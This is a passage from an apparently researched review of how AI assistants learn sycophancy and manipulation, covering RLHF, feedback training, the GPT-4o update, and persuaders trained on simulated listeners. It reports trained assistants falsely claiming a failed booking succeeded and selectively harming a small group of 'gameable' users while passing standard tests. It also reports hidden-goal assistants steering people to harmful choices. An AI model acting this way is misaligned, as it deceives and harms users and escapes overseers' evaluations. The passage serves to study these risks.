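The players became suspicious of the machine-learned attacker and gave fewer and fewer points to the adviser's answers, but by then the attacker had already done significant harm. Replacing the players' judgement with a language model's did not prevent the harm. When the researchers gave several language models the record of the same games and asked them to divide the points, the attack significantly lowered all of their scores.

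In the game, everyone saw the correct answer after each round. In medicine or law, people may wait months to find out whether advice was good, which would delay their suspicion. The wait would also make the attack harder, since the adviser's model needs data on who has been right.

### Why training on approval has two levels

In both experiments, someone set out to steer people, but developers of AI assistants usually just want answers that people like. They often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to get them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this training as two stages.

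In the first stage, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model that gives each answer a score *r*. The scores should predict the comparisons, usually through the quantal response formula from the security games, with the two answers' scores in place of expected payoffs and *λ* set to 1. In the second stage, training adjusts the assistant to maximize

average reward − (1/*β*) × distance from the original model,

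where a larger *β* means stronger optimization.

The reward model is a learned model of the follower. The assistant moves first by answering, and the person responds by approving or not. Training favors the answers that the reward model predicts people will approve of. The developer only aims for a high score, and the reward model learns what people approve of from their ratings, so nobody has to write down the lower-level problem or intend to exploit it. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, training can produce sycophancy, which is agreement with users or flattery at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

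In the idealized solution, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(*βr*), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model agrees 20% of the time. If people prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time, each unit of *β* multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

| Optimization strength *β* | Agreement if 60% prefer it | Agreement if 40% prefer it |
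|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

Strong optimization turns a mild preference in either direction into an almost fixed habit. But it can't amplify agreement with the false belief if the original model never agrees with it.

Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score responses to factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

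They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because that person may share the misconception. A thumbs-up button in a chat app collects ratings from the person who asked.

They also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the example, this change is a penalty of about 0.41 on each agreeing answer, which keeps agreement at 20% however large *β* is. Applying the penalty requires software that reliably detects agreement during training, and the assistant might learn to exploit that software's mistakes.

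### Learning to target a few users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained assistants on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly collected conversations, rated them and retrained. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though nobody gave the assistants a hidden goal.

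In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned it, so the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The assistant learned to recognize these users from their background information and gave harmful answers only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The airport police had to use the same patrol against every type of attacker, but an assistant that can tell its users apart can treat each type differently, so it can exploit the 2% without losing approval from the other 98%.

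Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard:

- **Adding safety data.** They mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the assistant's scores on safety tests.
- **Filtering the training data.** They had another language model remove conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the filter stopped the lies, and the assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking. In other settings, it learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

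Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity missed much of this behavior. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained assistant scored the same as the original. Real conversations would reveal more, but a random sample of 100 would have a 13% chance of including no targeted user.

Training accounted for only the next one or two turns, so this kind of steering doesn't depend on long-term planning. The researchers tried up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. The experiment had no real users, and the researchers designed it to reward harmful answers. It shows that an assistant can find and exploit a small group who reward such answers, but not how many people would.

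### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that the company had trained with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

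In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI didn't separate the effect of each change.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But such trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new signal had trained the model to earn the same kind of feedback, so the model could be expected to do well. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user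 trials look good.

### Newer evidence on approval and agreement

People sometimes approve of answers that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among the severe cases, potential to distort beliefs was the most common and appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. In these, the user usually sought validation, the assistant gave it, and the user built on it.

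In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate. This doesn't establish that training on ratings caused the behaviour, since people who want validation may rate it highly, but it shows why approval is a poor measure of benefit. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and a thumbs-up given before they sent the message wouldn't reflect that.

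Ratings collected for training show a weaker preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large datasets in which people compared answers. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less validating one by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

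The datasets differed most on mistaken moral claims. In Chatbot Arena, an open online comparison where people vote on answers, the difference in favour of validation was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, it was −2.3 points. This fits the conjecture that people are more biased when they rate answers to their own questions, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

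Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. One test measured social sycophancy, such as validating users and accepting their framing.

| Model | Before instruction training | After training on example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 77% | 74% |
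| OLMo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 88% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% |

Most of the increase in sycophancy came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before preference training. Across three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

These results are consistent with the two-stage analysis, which predicts that preference training will raise agreement on some questions and lower it on others. The models tested were trained on prepared preference datasets, whereas the GPT-4o update used ratings from the product's own users. The case against approval training is therefore stronger for live user feedback than for preference data in general.

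An assistant can also adapt to a user without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a description of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Inappropriate agreement also rose when the models saw an earlier conversation with a different person, so tailoring answers to the individual can explain only part of the effect. A long analytical text with no personal content slightly reduced such agreement.

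## Training persuaders on simulated listeners

The assistants in the last section learned to steer people as a side effect of training on approval. Several research teams now deliberately train language models to persuade. As with the reward schedules, training on people would take too many sessions, so the teams use another language model to simulate the listener.

The method used for airport patrols solves one linear program for each action the follower might take, so it doesn't suit free text. A message of 20 word pieces, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10⁹⁴ forms, and so can a reply of the same length. But a language model can assign a probability to any reply, given the conversation so far. A leader can therefore focus on a few replies that matter to it and use reinforcement learning to find messages that make the ones it prefers more likely.

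### Scoring a message by the replies it invites

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, applied this idea to games such as Werewolf. Two of the seven players are secretly werewolves, who pick a victim each night. By day, the surviving players each speak once, in a fixed order, and then vote on whom to eliminate. The current speaker is the leader and the next speaker is the follower. Training repeats four steps:

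1. A large language model drafts a statement for the speaker. It also writes three replies from the next player that would help the speaker and three that would hurt.
2. A smaller model, called the refiner, rewrites the draft in eight ways.
3. A frozen model stands in for the next player. For each version, it gives the probability of each of the six replies.
4. Training makes the refiner more likely to produce versions that score above the average of the eight.

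The score of a version *u* is

*R*(*u*) = Σₖ log *P*(*wₖ* | *u*) − Σₖ log *P*(*vₖ* | *u*),

where *w*₁ to *w*₃ are the wanted replies, *v*₁ to *v*₃ are the unwanted ones, and *P* is the frozen model's probability. In words, a statement scores well if it makes the wanted replies more likely relative to the unwanted ones. The probability of any exact sentence is tiny, so only the ratios matter. The example below uses invented numbers and one reply of each kind.

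| Version | Wanted reply, chances per billion | Unwanted reply, chances per billion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | −0.69 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 0.69 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 1.39 |

Version C wins, although it makes the wanted reply no more likely than A does. Training a refiner only to avoid unwanted replies seems to help little, however. An agent with such a refiner won 49% of its Werewolf matches against a standard agent, the same as with no refiner. Training only on wanted replies raised this to 64%, and training on both raised it to 70%.

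In the main test, Zhang and colleagues added the refiner to the strongest existing agent for each of three games and ran 500 matches per game with mixed groups of AI players.

| Game | Win rate without refiner | Win rate with refiner |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 38.6% | 44.7% |
| Avalon | 57.4% | 61.3% |
| One Night Ultimate Werewolf | 48.5% | 51.5% |

If the six types of agent filled the seats equally, each played Werewolf about 580 times, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 30. The gains in the other two games are small enough to be due to chance. The method also worked in simulated bargaining, where a refiner trained for the task raised a buyer's share of completed deals from 33% to 47%. Asking an untrained model to make the drafts more persuasive helped little in Werewolf.

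The score covers only the next reply. In one match, the agent was the Seer, a villager who can check one player's role each night, and had found that Player 5 was a werewolf. The draft announced this, which would have made the Seer an obvious target that night. The refined version instead pointed to Player 5's behaviour the day before and asked Player 3 for an opinion, and Player 3 agreed to vote against Player 5. But the score doesn't account for what the werewolves do at night, so the refiner can learn such caution only if the chosen replies happen to reflect it. Zhang and colleagues call influence on the next player a "first-order approximation" to influence on the whole game, because each reply affects those that follow.

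Every listener in training was a language model. The only test with people had 16 volunteers play five games of Werewolf each, always as the one human among six AI players. With the refiner, the strongest agent won 44.1% of the time and received 0.39 votes per game from the human players, compared with 41.3% and 0.54 without it. With only 80 games, the 2.8-point difference in win rate could easily be chance, and the test didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

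### Defining equilibrium for players who use language models

In a table game, the Stackelberg value is a clear standard for judging the leader's performance. Zhu (2025) tries to define an equilibrium for players who act through language models in *LLM-Stackelberg Games*. Each player chooses a prompt that tells its model how to reason, and the model then randomly samples a message or response. If the leader knows exactly how the follower's model works, the definition is close to that of an ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium, with the leader picking the best prompt given the follower's best response.

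Usually the leader has to guess. Zhu therefore also defines a "conjectural" equilibrium, in which the leader has a family of possible models of the follower, and two conditions hold:

- The leader's prompt earns the most it can against the model it has chosen.
- No other model in the family comes closer to the follower's real behaviour, averaged over the messages the leader's prompt produces.

The second condition tests the model only on messages that the leader sends. Suppose a charity can send a plain appeal or a personal story. Its model predicts that 30% of people will give after the plain appeal and 10% after the story, but the true figures are 30% and 50%. The charity always sends the plain appeal, sees 30% give, and has no reason to change its model. Both conditions hold and there is no model gap, even though sending the story would raise the share of people who give by 20 percentage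 points.

Zhu illustrates the definitions with a phishing email and made-up probabilities, so the paper provides terms for describing these games but no evidence about how well a leader would do in one.

### Comparing simulated listeners with people

Training tends to lead a persuader, like the reward-schedule adversaries, into unusual situations, and its simulated listener has to respond to them as a person would. To check whether the listener does, researchers need to know how people's beliefs change during a conversation, not just what they believe at the end.

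In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used a system called PersuasionTrace to record how people's agreement with a claim changed during a conversation. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100, talked with GPT-5, which argued the other side, and rated the claim again after each of its messages. The researchers sorted one group's ratings by pattern. In that group, 44 people's ratings hardly changed. Another 40 people's ratings changed a lot, mostly early on, and then went part of the way back.

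The researchers compared three simulated listeners. The first was a language model with an ordinary prompt. The second also had a list of related beliefs in its prompt. For the claim that social media makes people stupid, one such belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. The third kept its beliefs outside the language model, in a Bayesian network, which is a set of linked probabilities. A language model split each message into separate arguments, a fixed rule updated the relevant probabilities for each argument, and the language model then wrote a reply consistent with the updated probabilities.

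| | Ordinary prompt | Beliefs in prompt | Bayesian network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, scored by a language model (0–100) | 64.7 | 64.2 | 81.3 | 80.0 |
| Error in predicting a person's beliefs (0–1) | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1429 | 0.1507 |
| Gap between arguing for and against a claim | 0.154 | 0.236 | 0.077 | not measured |
| Extra movement from mere repetition | +0.076 | +0.098 | −0.069 | not measured |

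The human-likeness scores clearly favour the network, but they come from another language model, whose judgments of what sounds human may not match people's. The prediction errors are a more direct test, and they barely differ. They come from 76 people and a single claim, and Moore and colleagues call them a "pilot signal". The human figure is the error from using one person to predict another who started with similar beliefs. All three simulations beat it, but it is easy to beat, because a constant guess near the middle of a group usually predicts its members better than a randomly chosen member does.

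In the other rows, the two prompted listeners behave oddly. For example, GPT-5 moved the listener with beliefs in its prompt from 0.01 to 0.93 agreement with the claim that felons should regain the vote. When the same listener began at 0.99 and GPT-5 argued against the claim, it didn't move.

The repetition test used a persuader that just stated in every turn that the claim was true, or that it was false. This moved both prompted listeners more than GPT-5's arguments did. When the researchers ranked this persuader against five leading language models, it came second with the ordinary listener, first with the listener that had beliefs in its prompt, and last with the network. Training a persuader on a prompted listener could therefore produce one that repeats itself. All the human participants talked with GPT-5, so there is no direct evidence of how people would react to the repetition, but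 they seem unlikely to find it more convincing than an argument.

### Teaching a listener to follow an equation

Cheng and colleagues tried another way to control how simulated listeners change their minds. They had language models follow equations for belief updating, including the non-Bayesian ones in the section on persuasion. The models played the court in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published records run from 1674 to 1913.

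Large models could follow the equations when told to. When the evidence for conviction came first, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases after the first round if told to use Bayes' rule and in 26% if told to under-react. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell only from 47% to 41%. Even the large models convicted more often when the strongest evidence for guilt came first, although a Bayesian would reach the same final belief whatever the order.

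The researchers then trained three small models by reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − |model's stated belief − belief given by the equation|.

They tested the models on more extreme versions of equations used in training. In a separate experiment, they trained models on just one family of equations, Grether's, and tested them on other families.

| Model | Error on unseen settings, before and after | Error on unseen equations, before and after |
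|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 → 0.175 | 0.281 → 0.226 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.266 → 0.170 | 0.260 → 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.280 → 0.232 | 0.255 → 0.183 |
| Average reduction | 26.5% | about 18% |

After training, the stated beliefs were still wrong by an average of 0.19 on the unseen settings. An error of that size could easily lead a judge who convicts at 0.5 to the wrong verdict. The errors also measure how far the stated beliefs are from an equation's output, so a model could match the equation perfectly and still be a poor imitation of any real judge.

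To compare with real decisions, Cheng and colleagues fitted Grether's equation to the verdicts in each of 446 court sessions and put the fitted numbers in the prompts. Stronger models matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7 to 9.1% better with these numbers than with a description of the judge as a character. Part of the improvement may arise because the fitted numbers already reflect how harsh each session was.

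Small models trained to persuade listeners with a mixture of updating rules changed listeners' beliefs by 2.5 to 12% more than models trained only against Bayesian listeners. The advantage held even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. In the examples the researchers examined, the persuaders trained on the mixture put more emphasis on causal links, answered objections in advance and used weak evidence more carefully. This is consistent with the idea that no single plan suits every way of updating, but the gain is modest and every listener was again a language model.

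### Rewarding a change in belief

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a persuader for whole conversations. The listener was a frozen copy of Qwen3-14B with a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief, a threat to its identity or a dislike of pressure. In one scenario, a hospital's medical director has to persuade a senior doctor to replace a treatment protocol he helped invent.

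After each reply, the software made a temporary copy of the conversation and asked the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it had become more open to the proposal. The answer to question *k* after turn *t* gives

*sₜ,ₖ* = *P*(yes) − *P*(no).

If *Bₜ* is the average over the three questions, the reward for the turn is (*Bₜ* − *Bₜ*₋₁)/2. Over a conversation, these rewards add up to half the total change in *B*, so the persuader can't increase the total just by talking longer. Unlike the score in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, the training also gives each message credit for changes in later turns.

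In one test conversation, a lab manager was trying to get a professor to repeat an experiment before publication. The persuader's first two messages had almost no effect on the professor's answers. It then proposed a specific 30-day plan with no forms or committees, and two of the three answers changed from a firm no to a firm yes. The persuader earned 0.716 for that turn alone. Such jumps are common, with 83% of the answers within 0.05 of a completely certain yes or no. People's beliefs probably change less abruptly, and nobody can measure them this way.

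The persuader also got a reward for the listener's final decision and a score from another language model for its strategy. Results on 120 new scenarios depended heavily on how much weight training gave to belief change.

| Persuader | Full acceptance |
|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% |
| Best off-the-shelf model tested | 25.8% |
| Trained with no weight on belief change | 35.8% |
| Trained with a weight of 0.5 | 52.5% |
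| Trained with a weight of 1 | 30.0% |

Giving the belief reward some weight helps because the trainer compares four attempts at the same scenario, and all four often earn the same outcome reward, which leaves no basis for ranking them. With too much weight on belief, the persuader has little reason to seek outright agreement, because a listener who agrees on one condition has usually changed its mind almost as much as one who agrees outright. Open questions about the listener's concerns earned the most belief reward. Spelling out who would do what, and when, increased acceptance the most but earned the least belief reward.

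### From one simulated listener to another

Liu and colleagues then tried the trained persuader on two listeners it had never met, using 60 of the scenarios.

| Listener | Full acceptance, trained persuader | Full acceptance, best of three off-the-shelf models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (used in training) | 51.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0% | 38.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 28.3% |

The persuader learned more than how to exploit the quirks of Qwen3-14B. But the kinds of resistance that were hard to overcome differed between listener models. When the hidden profile included competing motives, the persuader succeeded 12.5% of the time with Qwen3-14B and 62.5% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

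An earlier study, *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), trained a small persuader with Llama-3.1-8B as the listener and measured how far listeners moved on a seven-point scale. Before training, a single message moved Mistral-7B by an average of 1.21 points and Llama-3.1-8B by −0.01. Training raised these figures to as much as 1.45 and 0.03. The persuader improved more with Mistral-7B, which it had not trained on, but the difference between the two listeners before training was five times as large as the biggest improvement, so a model's persuasiveness score means little unless the listener is named.

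A persuader that succeeds with a new simulated listener has learned more than the peculiarities of one model, but it may still be exploiting weaknesses that the simulations share. For example, the repeating persuader ranked near the top with both prompted listeners in PersuasionTrace, so it would pass a transfer test between them, but it would fail with the network.

In the test by Liu and colleagues, all three listeners also had the same written procedure for making decisions. They were to accept once every concern was resolved, and not to count a vague promise as resolving one. The persuader's prompt included advice to find out the listener's concerns before addressing them. A persuader that learned to offer detailed plans would do well with any model that followed this procedure, whether or not people decide that way.

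Unlike these listeners, people can also check a claim with a colleague or change their minds back the next morning. Cheng and You had 45 people judge only whether a simulated listener's changes of opinion looked reasonable, which is an easier standard to meet than predicting what those people would have done themselves.

In the reward-schedule experiments, researchers measured the model gap by running the same adversary on its learned follower and on new people. No comparable figure exists for these persuaders. The Werewolf test comes closest, but most of the voters were language models. Moore and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether persuaders that do well in simulation also work on people, and warn that an unfaithful simulator can "systematically favor the wrong strategies".

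## Whether persuasive models need to anticipate the listener

The designers of the persuaders in the last section used simulated listeners because they assumed a persuader has to predict how the listener will respond. But a persuader could also use the same approach with everyone, if it works on most people. Experiments on real people now show roughly how much predicting the individual helps.

### What a model of the individual is worth

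Let *u*(*m*, *i*) be how far message *m* moves person *i* toward the leader's goal. A leader who can't tell people apart does best with the message that has the highest average effect, while a leader who predicts everyone perfectly can pick the best message for each person. The second leader's advantage is

*V* = average over *i* of [max over *m* of *u*(*m*, *i*)] − max over *m* of [average over *i* of *u*(*m*, *i*)].

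*V* is zero when the same message works best on everyone, even if some people are much easier to persuade than others. It is large only when different messages work best on different people. The table shows two invented cases, each with listeners split evenly between two groups.

| Case | Message | Effect on group 1 | Effect on group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People differ a little | Facts | 10 | 8 | 9 |
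| | Story | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| People differ a lot | Facts | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| | Story | 4 | 12 | 8 |

When people differ a little, perfect tailoring achieves 9.5, only 0.5 more than sending everyone the facts. When they differ a lot, it achieves 12, a gain of 4. Mistakes also do more harm relative to the gain when people differ a little. Sending each group the wrong message then achieves 8, so the leader has to classify people correctly more than two thirds of the time to beat sending everyone the facts.

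A leader who sends everyone the same message still solves a leader-follower problem, but its follower is the average person.

### A game that rewards finding out what someone wants

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, built a game in which *V* is large. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe and want, and planning theory of mind is the use of that reasoning to change someone's mind.

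Two players discuss three proposals, A, B and C. Each proposal affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust, so there are nine facts. The persuader wants A and knows every fact. The target is missing four facts and initially prefers C. Two of the missing facts would lead the target to choose A, but if it learned all four, it would choose B. The persuader therefore has to reveal those two facts and withhold the other two.

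In "revealed" games, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In "hidden" games, it has to ask. A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly with repeats, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then hitting both helpful ones. The product peaks at 7.5% when *n* = 6.

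The researchers tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and human persuaders on three kinds of target. The first was a program, the "rational bot", that always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned values and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked. The second were people playing a role with assigned values, and the third were people acting on their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey.

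| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 succeeds | Human persuaders succeed | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% | Yes |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% | Yes |
| People, assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% | No |
| People, assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% | Yes |
| People, own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | No |
| People, own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% | Yes |

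When the bot's values were hidden, o3 did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5). Revealing five facts at random would have won 7.4% of games.

When people role-played the targets and their values were hidden, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game but won half the time. Moore and colleagues calculated that o3 would have won only 2% of games if the bot had chosen after the same conversations. Part of the difference arose because the bot kept its first choice when two options looked equally good, while people could go along with the persuader without being worse off. People chose better than the bot would have in 19% of games and almost never chose worse.

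For people acting on their own values, the pooled result is 66% for o3 and 45% for human persuaders. Most of that gap comes from the revealed games, of which o3 played only 18. The researchers also discarded more than half of the games in this experiment because the target's first choice didn't match the values inferred from the survey.

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade without planning around the other person's mind. In their account, o3 is good at choosing facts that suit a person it already knows about, but bad at finding out about the person. Human targets make up for this by volunteering information, and they respond to general arguments that would not affect the bot. Moore and colleagues acknowledge other explanations for the failure against the bot, such as weak multi-step planning or trouble with an unhelpful partner. They expect that human persuaders might do better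 than o3 with listeners who think carefully about each argument.

The tested version of o3 dates from April 2025 and is several generations old by late 2026. A newer model might ask better questions and beat the bot, but that wouldn't change the finding that o3 persuaded people even though it couldn't beat the bot.

One result suggests that knowing the listener helps. When the targets were people with their own values, o3's success rate rose from 43% to 94% if it could see their survey answers. But the increase is not significant when the excluded games are counted. The game was also designed so that the right facts depend on the target, which may not be true of ordinary political arguments.

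### What moved people in the largest experiments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. The effect of a conversation is how much average agreement differed from that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

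| Change to the persuader | Gain in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Personalization | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The gain from computing power is extrapolated beyond the largest models tested. Developers' training can matter more than size, since two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

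Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds of personalization. They gave the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, trained models on conversations labelled with personal data, and gave the reward model personal data. None of these added more than 1 point to the persuasive effect.

The reward model stands in for the follower. It is a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much people's opinions would change. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Predicting responses therefore helps, but personal data added so little that the advantage probably comes mostly from predicting what persuades people in general.

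Even a persuader with no personal data can react to what someone says during the conversation, so the 0.43 points measure only the value of adding that data. A fixed 200-word message by GPT-4.5, which couldn't react at all, moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. The fixed message therefore achieved about two thirds of the conversation's effect. Some of the remaining third may come from the conversation containing more information.

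The amount of information was the best predictor of persuasion. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects across all experimental conditions. Some techniques that depend on adapting to the listener did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. These included moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws on the listener's experiences.

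More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the instruction to use facts and evidence cut this share from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition. The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

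### The dispute over personal information

The best-known evidence for personalization is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. In half the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

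GPT-4 with personal data about its opponent raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human who had no such data. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which was not statistically significant. People who received the same data about their opponent did no better than those who didn't.

To measure the gain from personalization, we have to compare the two versions of GPT-4 directly. The ratio of their odds is 1.81/1.22, or about 1.49. The paper first reported this difference as significant (*p* = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error in September 2026. The correct value is *p* = 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% decrease in the odds to a 128% increase. The experiment is therefore compatible with both a large gain from personalization and no gain.

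An experiment would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as small as 0.43 points, assuming people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 people in each GPT-4 condition. They also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't present many facts. The choice of argument may matter more when there is room for only one, but this is a guess because the experiment didn't vary the length.

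Smaller experiments on personalization have given mixed results:

- In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a debating model that only personalized its arguments did worse than a simple one. A system that combined personalization with statistics did better.
- Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people charity appeals and let them give away a bonus of ten cents. Appeals matched to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity had an advantage in one experiment of about 640 people. In another of about the same size, appeals matched to the wrong kind of reader did worse.
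- Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested texts on 835 people. GPT-4's personalized texts changed opinions no more than neutral text did. All the persuasive texts were personalized, so the study can't isolate the effect of personalization, but it does show that personalizing a text isn't enough to make it persuasive.

The penalty for mismatched appeals fits the invented example above, in which a leader who often misjudges people would do better to treat them all alike.

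Live data about a person's body might be more useful than demographics. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. The chatbot received these measurements in half of the conversations. People moved toward its position in 53% of those conversations and 26% of the others. Before they knew about the sensing, they also rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data.

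This is the clearest recent evidence for adapting to the individual, but the chatbot received the data only alongside instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone. It then asked fewer questions and made more statements, which might be more persuasive to any listener. Giving the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate would show whether the data mattered. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, is also old.

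### Assistants with a hidden goal

In political persuasion, the listener can usually see which side the model is on. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested assistants that concealed their goal. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options before and after talking to an assistant.

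One assistant tried to help. A second had a hidden goal of steering the person toward a harmful option. A third had the same goal plus a set of established psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

| | Helpful assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
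| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the helpful assistant in financial decisions, which still leaves a large gap. Because the helpful assistant also moved people toward the good option, the gap compares harmful advice with good advice, not with having no assistant.

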